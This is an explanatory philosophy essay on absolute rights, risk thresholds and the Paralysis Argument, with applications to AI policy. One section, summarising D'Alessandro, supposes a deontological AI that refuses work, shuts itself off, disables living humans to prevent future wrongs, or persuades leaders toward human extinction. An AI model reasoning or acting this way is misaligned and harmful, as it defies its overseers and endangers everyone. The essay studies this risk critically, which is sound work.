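# Absolute rights under uncertainty and AI policies that might kill people

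## What is an absolute right, and why does uncertainty make trouble for it?

An absolute right is a moral claim against other people that no benefit entitles them to override. If people have an absolute right not to be killed, then killing an innocent person is wrong even to save a million others. Philosophers usually discuss such rights using cases where the facts are known. For example, the surgeon knows that the patient will die, or the judge knows that the prisoner is innocent. In ordinary life people almost never have that knowledge. Driving to the shops carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian, as treating a patient does of killing the patient. Anyone who believes in an absolute right not to be killed therefore has to say which chances of killing the right rules out, and the simple answers all have problems.

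### Deontology, side constraints and absolutism

Belief in absolute rights is one form of deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. The opposing view, consequentialism, holds that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the difference with a familiar case called Transplant. Five patients are dying of organ failure, and a surgeon could save them all by killing one healthy patient and transplanting the organs. If the killing would have no other important effects, such as scandal or panic about hospitals, consequentialists have to approve of it, while deontologists say the surgeon must not do it. Deontologists also allow people to do less than the best sometimes. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, imagines holding the last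 ticket to a play that someone else would enjoy somewhat more, and denies that he is morally required to give it up.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave an influential account of how rights could work this way. He treated a right as a side constraint, which limits what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than as a goal to promote. The difference matters when one violation would prevent several. Suppose a murderer is about to kill three people, and a bystander can stop him only by killing an innocent fourth person. If the aim were to minimize murders, the bystander should kill the fourth person. On Nozick's view the bystander must not, and the three deaths that follow are wrongs committed by the murderer, not the bystander.

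Nozick's argument for this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reconstructs it, starts with a single life. It makes sense to accept some pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Nozick denied that anything similar holds across a society. When one person dies for three others, he loses the only life he has, they keep theirs, and no larger being gains. The entry objects that this argument is too easy, and the complaint seems fair. A utilitarian (a consequentialist who counts only welfare) need not believe in any larger being. He can say that it is rational to keep total harm low, whoever suffers it, and that the single life is just a special case.

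A side constraint could still give way in an extreme emergency. An absolute constraint is a prohibition on a type of act that no amount of good can override, and absolutism is the view that such constraints exist. Philosophers often count Nozick as an absolutist, but it is not quite clear that he was one, because in a footnote about "catastrophic moral horror" he left open whether side constraints give way in such emergencies. Immanuel Kant, the standard example of an absolutist, endorsed the old saying that one should do justice though the world perish. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, another absolutist, complained in her essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" that moral philosophers since the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had abandoned a central part of the Hebrew-Christian ethic, the teaching that some things are forbidden whatever the consequences. *(Anscombe on) Absolute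 Prohibitions* (2019) quotes her list, which includes killing the innocent for any purpose, punishing one person for another's crime, treachery and idolatry.

Absolutists can value welfare and agree that saving more lives is better, as long as respect for the right always comes first. Philosophers call this ranking lexical priority, after the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Under this ranking, no number of lives saved can justify violating the right.

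Many people find that too much to accept when many lives are at stake. If torturing one innocent person were the only way to find a hidden nuclear device and save a million others, they would find it absurd for a theory to forbid it. Moderate deontology holds that a constraint can be overridden when enough is at stake. A moderate might say that it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives, but permissible to save a thousand. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls such a prohibition a threshold constraint. Critics ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. They also find it odd that an agent who is one life short of the threshold could drag one more person into danger, which would make the prohibited act permissible and save that person along with the rest.

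Both absolutists and moderates usually apply their constraints to what people do, not to what they let happen. Holding a baby's head under water until it drowns is killing, while walking past a baby that lies face down in a puddle is failing to save it. That failure may be terrible, but on most deontological views it does not violate the same constraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, anti-consequentialists almost universally see a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, while consequentialists see none. Absolutists in particular need the distinction. An absolute duty to prevent every death would be impossible to obey when someone has one rope and people are drowning on both sides of the boat, but it is normally possible to avoid killing anyone. Where exactly the line falls is a further question. Some deontologists say that a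 person who turns a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one has only redirected a threat, and has not killed in the sense the constraint covers.

The distinction also favors inaction. If an official calls off a dangerous rescue and fifty people drown, he has allowed fifty deaths but violated nobody's right not to be killed. If he orders the rescue and the helicopter crashes onto a bystander, he may have violated that right, which an absolutist says he must never do. But when he makes the choice, he does not know whether it will lead to these deaths.

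### What a person ought to do without knowing the facts

In 1991, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson devised a case that separates two senses of "ought". A physician, Jill, is deciding which of three drugs to give her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

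Given all the facts, she ought to prescribe the cure, whichever it is. A fully informed doctor would do so. Given her evidence, she ought to prescribe drug A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, which uses the case to introduce the subject, calls the first an objective or fact-relative "ought" and the second an evidence-relative one. It gives two reasons for thinking that the objective sense cannot be the only one. People would blame Jill for prescribing B even if B turned out to be the cure. And she cannot follow the instruction "prescribe the cure", because she does not know how. (There is a further question whether her evidence or her actual beliefs should count, since a careless doctor may believe things that the medical literature gives her no reason to believe. In Jackson's case the two agree.)

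Jill knows that drug A is certain to be the wrong choice in the objective sense, because either B or C would be better. So it cannot be right in general to do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Jill would then choose drug B, which has an even chance of being the best option, over drug A, which has none. The right choice depends on how bad the mistakes would be as well as how likely they are.

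Expected utility theory is the standard way to weigh possible outcomes by their probability. It gives each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strong the reasons are for bringing it about. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. The encyclopedia's entry assigns +100 to a complete cure, +90 to a partial cure and −100 to John's death. Drug B scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and so does drug C. Drug A scores 90 if we treat a partial cure as certain.

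Those figures treat a death as only as bad as clearing up a rash is good, which is obviously too lenient. Suppose instead that John's death is worth −1,000,000, and that further research makes it increasingly likely that B is the cure. Once the chance that B kills him falls below about one in 100,000, B has the higher expected utility, and Jill should prescribe it to gain the last ten points' worth of clear skin. A larger penalty for death would lower the acceptable chance, but not to zero. Most people accept this, since doctors do prescribe drugs with very rare fatal side effects for minor complaints. But if no amount of benefit can make up for a killing, as an absolutist holds, it is not obvious why a small enough chance of killing would be acceptable.

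The formula doesn't require utilities to measure welfare, and Lazar, a deontologist, argues that the theory is flexible enough to include what deontologists care about. He concedes that they have been slow to try, which has given consequentialists an advantage. He thinks they also have a practical reason to catch up, because engineers build artificial agents using probability and decision theory, and he expects all those agents to be consequentialists if nobody supplies a deontological version.

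### Huemer's three answers

Huemer (2010), an opponent of absolutism, states the difficulty most clearly in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. An absolutist holds that some types of act are wrong whatever the consequences, if the agent knows that he is performing one. But an act may instead have a probability *p*, on the agent's evidence, of being of such a type. Huemer sees three things an absolutist could say about that act.

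1. Zero Risk Tolerance: the act is wrong, regardless of the good it would do, whenever *p* is above 0.
2. Maximal Risk Tolerance: the act is wrong regardless of the good it would do only when *p* is 1. At any lower probability, enough good can justify it.
3. Risk Threshold: there is some probability *t* between 0 and 1. If *p* is above *t*, no amount of good can justify the act; if *p* is below *t*, enough good can.

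Zero Risk Tolerance appears to forbid nearly everything, which is the paralysis problem. A Risk Threshold is closer to what most people would say at first, but it can permit each of two acts and yet forbid doing both, which is the agglomeration problem. Defenders of each view have replies to these problems. Maximal Risk Tolerance is the least promising of the three views.

Almost no act has a probability of exactly 1 of killing an innocent person. A man who fires a rifle at a sleeping stranger may be almost sure he will kill him, but the cartridge could be a dud, or the stranger could already be dead. A judge who frames a defendant might, by coincidence, have picked the real culprit. If the constraint applies only at certainty, it applies to neither of them, and whether they act wrongly depends on how much good they expect to do. On his blog, Fake Nous, Huemer grants that this answer avoids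 the absurd prohibitions of zero tolerance. But he objects that it leaves the absolutist with a prohibition that never, or almost never, applies to a real act and is therefore pointless.

The absolutist could reduce this problem by requiring the benefits to be far greater than the harm whenever the harm is uncertain. Huemer allows for this. But then the surgeon in Transplant, who can never be quite certain that the healthy patient will die, may operate if enough people need organs, as a moderate deontologist would also say. The absolutist and the moderate would disagree only about cases where the death is certain, and those never arise.

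Maximal Risk Tolerance holds that the right forbids an act only if the probability of killing is exactly 1. An absolutist could sensibly settle for everyday certainty, such as the rifleman's knowledge that he is going to kill someone, but that would mean giving up Maximal Risk Tolerance. If 99.9 per cent counts as certain and 60 per cent does not, there is a line somewhere between them, and the view has become a Risk Threshold with a high value of *t*. A person deciding whether to act is in Jill's position and needs to know what the right requires on the evidence available. It therefore doesn't help to say that the right forbids actual killings regardless of their probability, though that may be true of the objective "ought".

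### Two kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" now has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A moderate deontologist's threshold is the amount of good needed to justify violating a constraint, even knowingly. A probability threshold is the probability of a violation above which an act is forbidden, whatever its benefits.

Suppose a moderate holds that killing one innocent person is permissible only to save at least 1,000 others. Huemer suggests a natural way to extend such a view to risk. If a certain violation gives a reason of weight *W* against acting, a probability *p* of violation gives a reason of weight *p* × *W*. A 1 per cent chance of killing someone would then need a benefit worth about ten lives. An absolutist who sets a probability threshold at 0.1 per cent rules out the same 1 per cent chance, whether the act would save ten lives or a billion. He considers benefits only when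 the risk is below his threshold, at 0.05 per cent for example. For the moderate, a large enough benefit can change the verdict at any level of risk.

### Why AI policies raise the problem

An AI transition policy is a decision by a company or a state about whether, when and how to build AI more capable than people, or to hand power to it. The most radical possible result is AI succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the holder of power or as the main form of intelligent life. Few people who favour building such systems propose killing anyone, and succession could in principle happen without any killing. But many of them accept some chance that people now alive will die or lose their place in the world, for example because the systems escape control, in return for benefits that could be enormous. A consequentialist can weigh that chance against the benefits. A moderate deontologist can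 do much the same while giving the deaths more weight, and if the benefits are large enough they may pass any threshold of stakes he would set. An absolutist cannot appeal to the size of the benefits until he has said what probability of killing people the right not to be killed allows.

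## If every risk of violating a right is forbidden, is anything permitted?

Zero Risk Tolerance, the first of Huemer's three answers, appears to forbid nearly everything, and two arguments lead to that conclusion. The simpler one concerns tiny chances, since any act might kill somebody for all anyone knows. It troubles only people who think no benefit can justify a risk of killing. The other, the Paralysis Argument, concerns near certainties. Over the centuries, an ordinary trip to the shops will almost surely lead to many deaths and prevent about as many. This troubles anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it, including moderates who would accept a small risk in a good cause.

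### Tiny chances

A man who drives to work might hit a cyclist. If he walks, he might distract a driver who then hits a cyclist. If he stays home and cooks for a friend, he might poison her. Zero tolerance of such risks forbids all three, however unlikely the accidents are. It also forbids a vaccine that kills one recipient in ten million during an epidemic that kills one person in ten.

A man who stays in bed isn't normally killing anyone, but he might be violating another absolute constraint, since absolutists tend to believe in more than one. Huemer's example is the constraint against breaking promises. Whatever a person is about to do, there is some chance that he once promised not to do it and has forgotten. If every risk of breaking a promise is absolutely wrong, it is wrong for him to get up, because he might have promised to stay in bed, and wrong for him to stay there, because he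 might have promised to be somewhere else. Zero tolerance for risk then forbids all his options and gives him no way to choose among them.

The obvious fix is to ignore very small chances, which replaces zero tolerance with a probability threshold. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh suggests a more principled one in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020). She builds on Fiona Woollard's theory that the constraint against harming protects people's ownership of their own bodies. A woman's body is hardly hers if others may damage it whenever that would be useful, or if she must put it at the service of whoever needs it. Unruh points out that a ban on all risk would threaten the same ownership. Using one's body or belongings always carries some risk to other people, so someone who may never endanger anyone may never use them. She concludes that people may impose a risk if it is small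 and if giving up that kind of activity would seriously restrict them. This permits cooking with gas but not dropping stones from a balcony for fun, which people can give up without losing much.

This seems right as far as it goes, and an absolutist could take it as an account of what the right covered in the first place. But he would still have to say how small the risk must be. Unruh also thinks the permission doesn't help against the Paralysis Argument, where the chance of causing a death is close to 1.

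### How a trip to the supermarket causes deaths

*The Paralysis Argument*, a 2019 working paper by William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen, philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, was published in the journal *Philosophers' Imprint* in 2021. It starts from a fact about conception. About 200 million sperm compete to fertilize an egg, and a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one succeeds. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly speeds up or slows down many other people's journeys. If one of those people conceives a child later that day, it will probably be a different child from the one who would otherwise have been born.

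A single trip may not do this. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably altered a conception once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives, assuming each person produces one child. (That figure looks too high, since a lifetime has fewer than 30,000 days.) But they need only a significant chance of altering a conception, and they add that a small change to someone's day will slightly change the days after it.

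Once a different child exists, everything that child does depends partly on the trip, including how the child affects other people's journeys and which children they have. On the figures MacAskill and Mogensen cite, an average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so about one motorist in a hundred will be involved in a fatal crash. By the time the trip has changed the identities of a few hundred motorists, it has probably led to several deaths. It has probably also prevented several, because the motorists who were never born would have had crashes of their own. The deaths caused and the deaths prevented both keep growing in number, perhaps into the millions. The person who went out for milk has no idea who the victims will be, and no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents, or fewer.

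### Why the rescues don't make up for the deaths

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a deontologist cannot defend a trip to the supermarket by saying, as a consequentialist might, that the deaths it causes and the deaths it prevents cancel out. Their example is a case they call the Dice of Fortuna. A sealed box holds two enchanted dice with an unknown number of sides. If someone shakes the box and the dice come up below their average, a life is saved. If they come up average or higher, somebody dies. Whoever shakes the box earns a dollar. Most deontologists would say that shaking it is wrong, because neither the chance of saving one person nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing another. The trip to the supermarket seems wrong for the same reason, since it also causes some deaths and prevents others, and the shopper gains only some milk.

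The general argument combines two principles. The first is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The second, the harm-benefit asymmetry, is that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for giving people benefits of the same size. Philippa Foot's case of a rescuer in a jeep shows why deontologists need both. He is driving to a beach to save five people from the tide, and can reach them in time only by running over a pedestrian on a narrow path. Most people think he must stop. The difference between doing and allowing doesn't fully explain this, because if he drove on he would be actively saving five people as well as killing one. Deontologists also have to say that the reasons against killing the pedestrian outweigh the reasons for saving the five.

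MacAskill and Mogensen need one more claim, which is less familiar. Someone might think that doing good oneself is better than letting it happen, by as much as doing harm is worse than letting it happen. They reply with a case about medicine. An agent has the only vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. If there were a large bonus for saving people oneself, he should save the one, but clearly he should let the five be saved. (Strictly, this shows only that any bonus is small, but a small bonus wouldn't rescue the shopper.)

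Suppose, for illustration, that allowing a death counts as −1, causing one counts as −10, and a rescue counts as +1 whoever brings it about. If the trip causes one death and one rescue, its indirect effects score −10 + 1 = −9. If the shopper stays at home, he has no reason to expect more or fewer accidents and lucky escapes, but he will only have allowed them, so one of each scores −1 + 1 = 0. Even if causing a death were only 1.1 times as bad as allowing one, the trip would score −0.1 for each pair of a death and a rescue, and thousands of pairs would still matter far more than a bottle of milk. If causing a rescue also counted ten times as much as allowing one, the trip would score −10 + 10 = 0 and its indirect effects would give him no reason to stay at home, which is why the medicine case matters.

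To handle uncertainty, MacAskill and Mogensen follow Lazar in using expected utility theory, with utilities that reflect who did what to whom. They give the constraint against harm a heavy weight but never assume that it is absolute. A moderate deontologist therefore cannot escape their argument by pointing out that his constraints give way when enough is at stake.

An absolutist who agrees that these distant deaths count as killings reaches the same conclusion faster. The trip will almost certainly cause some of them, so even a high probability threshold would forbid it. This gives him an obvious motive to deny that they count. Someone who delays a stranger in traffic has not, in any ordinary sense, killed the people whom the stranger's great-grandchildren run over.

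MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that, on standard deontological views, people should try to do as little as possible, even when they could do good. A woman who saves a drowning child becomes partly responsible for everything the child and its descendants ever do, and that will probably matter more, for good and ill, than the rescue. Even a person who wanted to avoid acting by shutting himself in a bunker in Utah would first have to buy it, travel there and stock it with food. MacAskill and Mogensen mention that devout Jains have sometimes ended their lives by sitting still until they starved, so as to harm no living thing. But they consider their own conclusion absurd, and want deontologists to say which premise they will give up.

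### How strong does the asymmetry have to be?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, challenges a part of the paralysis argument that MacAskill and Mogensen don't defend. Whether an act's benefits can make up for its harms depends on how many benefits there are, as well as on how much more the harms weigh. Having a child has endless unforeseeable effects, good and bad, yet most deontologists who have thought carefully about procreation think it permissible. The post argues that they therefore can't believe in an asymmetry between harms and benefits strong enough to forbid such acts, and that they have no more reason to accept paralysis than anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

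This is a good point about what deontologists believe, but it doesn't quite answer the argument. Suppose the trip leads to twenty benefits for every death. Its score is then −10 + 20 = 10, which looks fine. But if the shopper stays at home, other people will still enjoy about twenty benefits for every death, and the score is −1 + 20 = 19. Staying at home is still better, however good the future is. The objection therefore needs a further claim, that a person may choose an option with a good score even when another has a better one. Deontologists usually believe something like this, as in Lazar's example of the theatre ticket. It is less clear that they can use it to permit an act that will cause thousands of deaths, though never acting again would be a very large sacrifice.

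### Do distant deaths count as harm the shopper has done?

The philosopher James Lenman has argued that an effect should not ordinarily concern us if even an ideally conscientious person could not have foreseen it. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseen" could mean here. If it meant that the agent was able to know the harm would definitely happen, reckless driving would be fine as long as the driver wasn't sure to hit anyone. A fixed probability threshold also fails, because a chance small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be too large when a million are. If the test depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, their method already includes it.

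Unruh thinks there is a simpler answer. Anyone can foresee that somebody will die because of a trip to the supermarket, even if nobody can foresee who or when. She compares this to the case of a person who tips an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will someday poison the water, and who isn't excused by his ignorance of the details.

The example is persuasive, but others support the opposite conclusion. A doctor who has cured several thousand motorists can predict that some of them will later be in fatal crashes. Hardly anyone thinks this gives the doctor a reason not to cure them. So foreseeable harm can't be enough on its own to forbid an act. Perhaps it matters that the patients freely make their own decisions on the road, and that the deaths are their responsibility, not the doctor's.

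Against this, MacAskill and Mogensen offer the case of an arms trader. A dictator wants to buy weapons that he will use to murder civilians. If the trader refuses, a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale. The trader should still refuse, and the natural explanation is that by selling, he would help to harm the victims, even though the dictator gives the orders. Foot similarly observed that having someone killed is not strictly killing him, but seems morally just the same.

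The case shows that a harm can be attributed to a person when it comes about through someone else's choices, but not that it always can. The trader knows what this customer is planning and supplies the means, while the doctor and the shopper have no such knowledge. Even so, the objection can't defeat the whole argument, because many of the later deaths will come from a moment's inattention, and some will involve no human choice at all.

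Another possibility is that the causal chain is too tangled for a supermarket trip to count as doing harm. On Woollard's theory, an agent does harm only if every link between the behaviour and the harm meets certain conditions. There are too many links to count between the trip and a death two centuries later, and each has some chance of failing the conditions, so it seems almost certain that at least one does. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a thought experiment. An illusionist called Fantastico invites a member of the audience to press a button on a mystery box with millions of hidden mechanisms. He doesn't know how the box works, but he knows that when it stops, the person in the middle of the front row will be dead. Anyone who presses the button has killed that person, however the box works.

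They are surely right about the box. But it also differs from the supermarket trip in more than complexity. The person in the front row is safe before anyone presses the button and certain to die afterwards, whereas it is hard to think of anyone, living or future, whose chance of an early death rises when a shopper drives past.

Another objection is that a person is harmed only if he would otherwise have been better off, so an act cannot harm people who would never have existed without it. Eventually that will include everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many deontologists reject this account of harm, and that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone alive existed because of the act. Until then, some of the people who exist because of it will run over others who would have existed anyway.

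The remaining worry is that sitting still may not count as merely allowing things to happen. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first moves. Staying there looks like killing. Bennett's own theory counts staying still as doing whenever the result depends on the agent keeping completely still, and one could argue that the exact course of the future always depends on that. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from Warren Quinn, in which a man in a sealed room is holding a net that will catch five falling people. But if he keeps still, settling dust will complete a circuit and set off an explosion that kills somebody else. They agree with Quinn that he may keep still, so staying motionless must usually be closer to allowing than to doing, though they admit they aren't totally confident. Unruh adds that deontologists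 would gain little by showing that every option, including stillness, counts as doing harm. They would presumably then have to choose whichever did the least, which could take over their lives just as completely.

### Nobody's prospects get worse

The most promising reply relies on a difference between the shopper and the man at the mystery box. The shopper's trip to the supermarket might lead to the early death of a particular person who will be alive in 200 years, or it might prevent it, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. The same is true for everyone else, except that the shopper also gets his milk. Judged ex ante, by each person's prospects at the time of the act, the trip is better for the shopper and worse for nobody, so it seems that he could justify it to everyone.

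MacAskill and Mogensen consider this reply and reject it because of an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance with an on-board AI. If a pedestrian is in the way and stopping would result in the deaths of more than one patient on board, the AI will keep the ambulance from stopping. If everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong to buy it, for the same reason that it is wrong for the rescuer in the jeep to drive on. If they are right, improving everyone's prospects doesn't cancel the constraint against harm.

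Unruh defends a version of the reply that is meant to survive this example. She compares two things that Ann might do on a motorway bridge. In the first case, Ann puts a rock on the railing, from which it will probably fall onto the traffic. In the second, a rock is already there and Ann can't simply remove it, but she swaps it for an identical one that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment and so onto a different car. If somebody is hit, Ann will have done harm in both cases, but in the second the drivers were already in danger and she hasn't increased the danger to any of them. Unruh also gives a more everyday example, in which a cyclist joins the morning rush and slightly shifts everyone's position. This changes who gets a puncture from a piece of broken glass, but doesn't make anyone more likely to get one.

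She thinks the supermarket trip is like swapping the rocks, and that this makes the reason against the trip much weaker. Deontologists already say something similar about cases without risk. They think it is easier to justify killing a victim to save somebody else if a villain would kill the victim anyway. In a later article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh explores the stronger claim that when behaviour doesn't increase anyone's ex ante risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the made-up scores above, a death caused by the trip would then count as −1, the same as a death the shopper allows, and staying at home would lose its advantage.

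As for the ambulance, Unruh argues that the constraint applies to each harm separately and not to a person's overall prospects. A company whose product raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another by the same amount still needs to justify raising the first risk. Similarly, the special ambulance makes people more likely to be run over, and the better care that others receive is a separate benefit. If a town instead bought an ordinary extra ambulance, it would cause occasional accidents, but the town could train its drivers to prevent just as many. Unruh thinks the constraint would not count against that purchase, because nobody's risk of being run over would go up.

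The same distinction explains why it is wrong to shake Fortuna's box. The dice add a new way for people to be killed, and the chance of saving someone from another cause of death does not cancel that. The shopper only changes who suffers the car crashes and illnesses that people were already at risk of.

One difficulty with this solution is that it depends on how finely we divide up the harms. If we describe them very broadly, for example as "dying early", the special ambulance makes nobody more likely to suffer harm and the objection returns. If we describe them very narrowly, as "being run over by a descendant of the driver whom the shopper delayed", even the trip to the supermarket raises somebody's risk. Unruh's examples suggest that "being run over" is about right, which seems sensible, but a general rule would strengthen her case.

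The Forum post reaches a similar position with a different example. Eric is on his way to rob a bank when another driver cuts him off, so the robbery happens a few minutes late. The other driver in a sense caused this robbery, since a slightly different one would otherwise have occurred, but nobody would say that the driver harmed the people in the bank. One commenter says that the ordinary notion of causation is narrower than the one in the Paralysis Argument. When people say that carbon emissions caused a flood, they mean that the emissions made such floods more likely, not just that the weather would otherwise have been different.

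This looks to me like the right kind of answer, and an absolutist could use it too.

He could defend a ban on acts that make somebody more likely to be killed, rather than on every act that leads to a killing. That would solve the problem of the shopper's effects on distant generations, but not the problem of tiny chances, because driving to the supermarket does slightly raise the risk to pedestrians along the road.

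### Does it help that the shopper intends no harm?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell discusses another solution, which he credits to his colleague David O'Brien. According to the doctrine of double effect, harm that a person intends, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than equal harm that he merely foresees. The shopper doesn't intend anyone's death, even as a means of getting his milk, so he would be allowed to go out if constraints covered only intended harm.

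In *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, Chappell (2021) thinks this works but has an implication most deontologists would reject. The rescuer in the jeep doesn't intend the pedestrian's death either, so he could drive on, and they want to say that he must stop. Chappell suspects that their intuitions mostly track how vivid a harm is. The pedestrian is right in front of the jeep, while the victims of the supermarket trip are faceless and far away. If vividness is a poor reason for giving a harm more weight, he argues, constraints against nearby harms become harder to justify as well. Vividness may explain some of the difference in intuitions, but Unruh's account offers another explanation. The rescuer puts the pedestrian in far more danger than she was in before, while the shopper does nothing like that to anyone in the distant future.

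### Living for posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. Their argument assumes that an act's intended benefits are small compared with its unforeseeable effects. This need not hold for acts meant to improve the whole long-term future, such as preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity. They quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Benefits that large might outweigh the harms, even with the extra weight a deontologist gives them.

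But this permits only acts that serve the distant future, so a deontologist could avoid paralysis only by devoting more or less their whole life to such acts. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this. They say consequentialism is just as demanding, and deontologists would have to stop objecting that it demands too much.

The Forum post replies that the escape fails by the argument's own standards. Anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes suffering on an astronomical scale more likely. If harms weigh much more than benefits, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident enough of a good result to proceed. The reply is weaker against someone who works to make the future better rather than longer, though their efforts could go wrong too.

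An absolutist can't take this way out. It requires that sufficiently large benefits can justify doing harm, as Southan explains in *Summary*, a short guide to the argument. An absolutist denies that any benefits can justify killing, including those from advanced AI.

### Could a deontological AI be dangerous?

Someone who finds the conclusion absurd will go on buying milk, but D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, worries that an AI system might not react the same way. Deontology seems a natural moral code for a machine because it tells agents not to harm people. But if harms count for much more than benefits, creating a new person can look wrong even if most lives are fairly good, because the good may not outweigh the bad by enough. A system that followed this reasoning might conclude that it would be best if people stopped having children.

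The AI might then refuse to help, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro doubts that we can rely on this, partly because its developers would probably replace it. Suppose it expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to create 10²³ new beings. If it wants to minimize its own wrongdoing over time, it might disable the ten billion or so people alive now rather than help create them. A system that refused to commit any wrong, even to avoid committing more later, might still try to persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should die out.

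The violent version of this story depends on a disputed reading of deontology. On Nozick's view of side constraints, an agent may not kill now to avoid worse violations later, and many deontologists would say the same even if the later violations would be the agent's own. D'Alessandro notes that the reading that allows such killing has several prominent defenders, so the danger doesn't come only from misunderstanding deontology. He also thinks Unruh has the correct answer to the Paralysis Argument, which would remove one source of the trouble but leave the argument against having children.

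D'Alessandro argues that adding an absolute rule against causing serious harm brings back the absolutist's problem with risk. With zero tolerance for risk, the system could not act at all. With a probability threshold, its designers would also have to tell it what to do when every option was above the threshold, for example when it could avoid human extinction only by causing a thousand deaths.

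## Can a probability threshold separate forbidden risks from permitted ones?

A probability threshold would let an absolutist drive to the shops. Suppose he sets the threshold at a 1 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. The drive has perhaps one chance in ten million of killing a pedestrian, so he may weigh that risk against the benefit of the errand. Firing a rifle at a sleeping stranger carries a risk far above the threshold, so he must not do it even to save a city.

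The threshold, *t*, is an upper limit on risk, and an act below it must still do enough good to be permissible. A man who runs a 0.5 per cent risk of killing somebody to win a bet stays under the threshold but still acts wrongly, because winning a bet doesn't do enough good to justify the risk. The value of *t* can also differ between constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the more plausible version, and surely it is, since a 5 per cent chance of killing someone is much worse than a 5 per cent chance of breaking a promise.

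Criminal courts work in roughly this way. A jury can convict if it is sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant is guilty, even if it isn't certain. Lazar's *In dubious battle* (2018) considers applying an equivalent standard to killing in general, when the person who might kill doesn't know all the relevant facts.

### Why 0.1 per cent and not 0.2?

There is no obvious reason to set the threshold for killing at 0.1 per cent rather than 0.2 per cent. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, gives an example with lower stakes. A man has tickets to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. It would be strange if he could go with a clear conscience when the chance that he promised was 27 per cent, but was strictly forbidden to go when it was 28 per cent. Tarsney thinks we need to explain both why an act should switch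 so abruptly from permissible to wrong and why it should switch at one probability rather than another. It is also unclear how anyone could find out what that probability is.

Plenty of sensible rules have arbitrary cut-offs. A legislature chooses a speed limit, for example, because drivers need a definite number, and a slightly different one would have done just as well. But absolutists don't usually think that anybody chose how far the right not to be killed extends.

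They could say instead that the boundary is vague. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes someone who could shoot an attacker in self-defence while a bystander runs towards the line of fire. If shooting is wrong because it would seriously endanger her, it can't become permissible just because the shooter makes her very slightly safer by aiming a millimetre further away. "Seriously endangering" has no precise boundary, any more than "bald" does, and for some middling risks there may be no definite answer. Tenenbaum admits that this creates a familiar puzzle. If a tiny reduction in risk never makes a forbidden act permissible, then apparently a long series of them never does either, and every known way of blocking that inference has drawbacks.

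Vagueness would explain why nobody can name the number. But the absolutist also has to explain why so much changes around it. A moderate deontologist thinks that a slightly larger risk needs a slightly larger benefit to justify it. On the threshold view, saving a few lives might justify a risk just below *t*, while saving a billion could not justify one just above it. The absolutist could smooth this out by demanding more and more as the risk approaches *t*. He might require ten lives saved when the risk is half the threshold, 90 when it is nine-tenths and 990 when it is 99 hundredths, with no upper limit. The sudden jump would then disappear, though he still couldn't say why the limit lies where it does. (Tarsney tries to derive it from a principle of rational choice and gets 50 per cent in the simplest cases, which he concedes seems much too lenient for a judge who might be punishing an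 innocent person.)

This objection is a minor problem for absolutists, but it probably does not refute their view. Moderates have the same trouble saying how many lives saved would justify a killing.

### Two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, raises a harder problem. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A man with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He believes that he should kill a murderer to save the murderer's victims, but must never kill an innocent person, even one who is about to cause deaths by accident. He can't tell whether the skiers know they are about to kill people.

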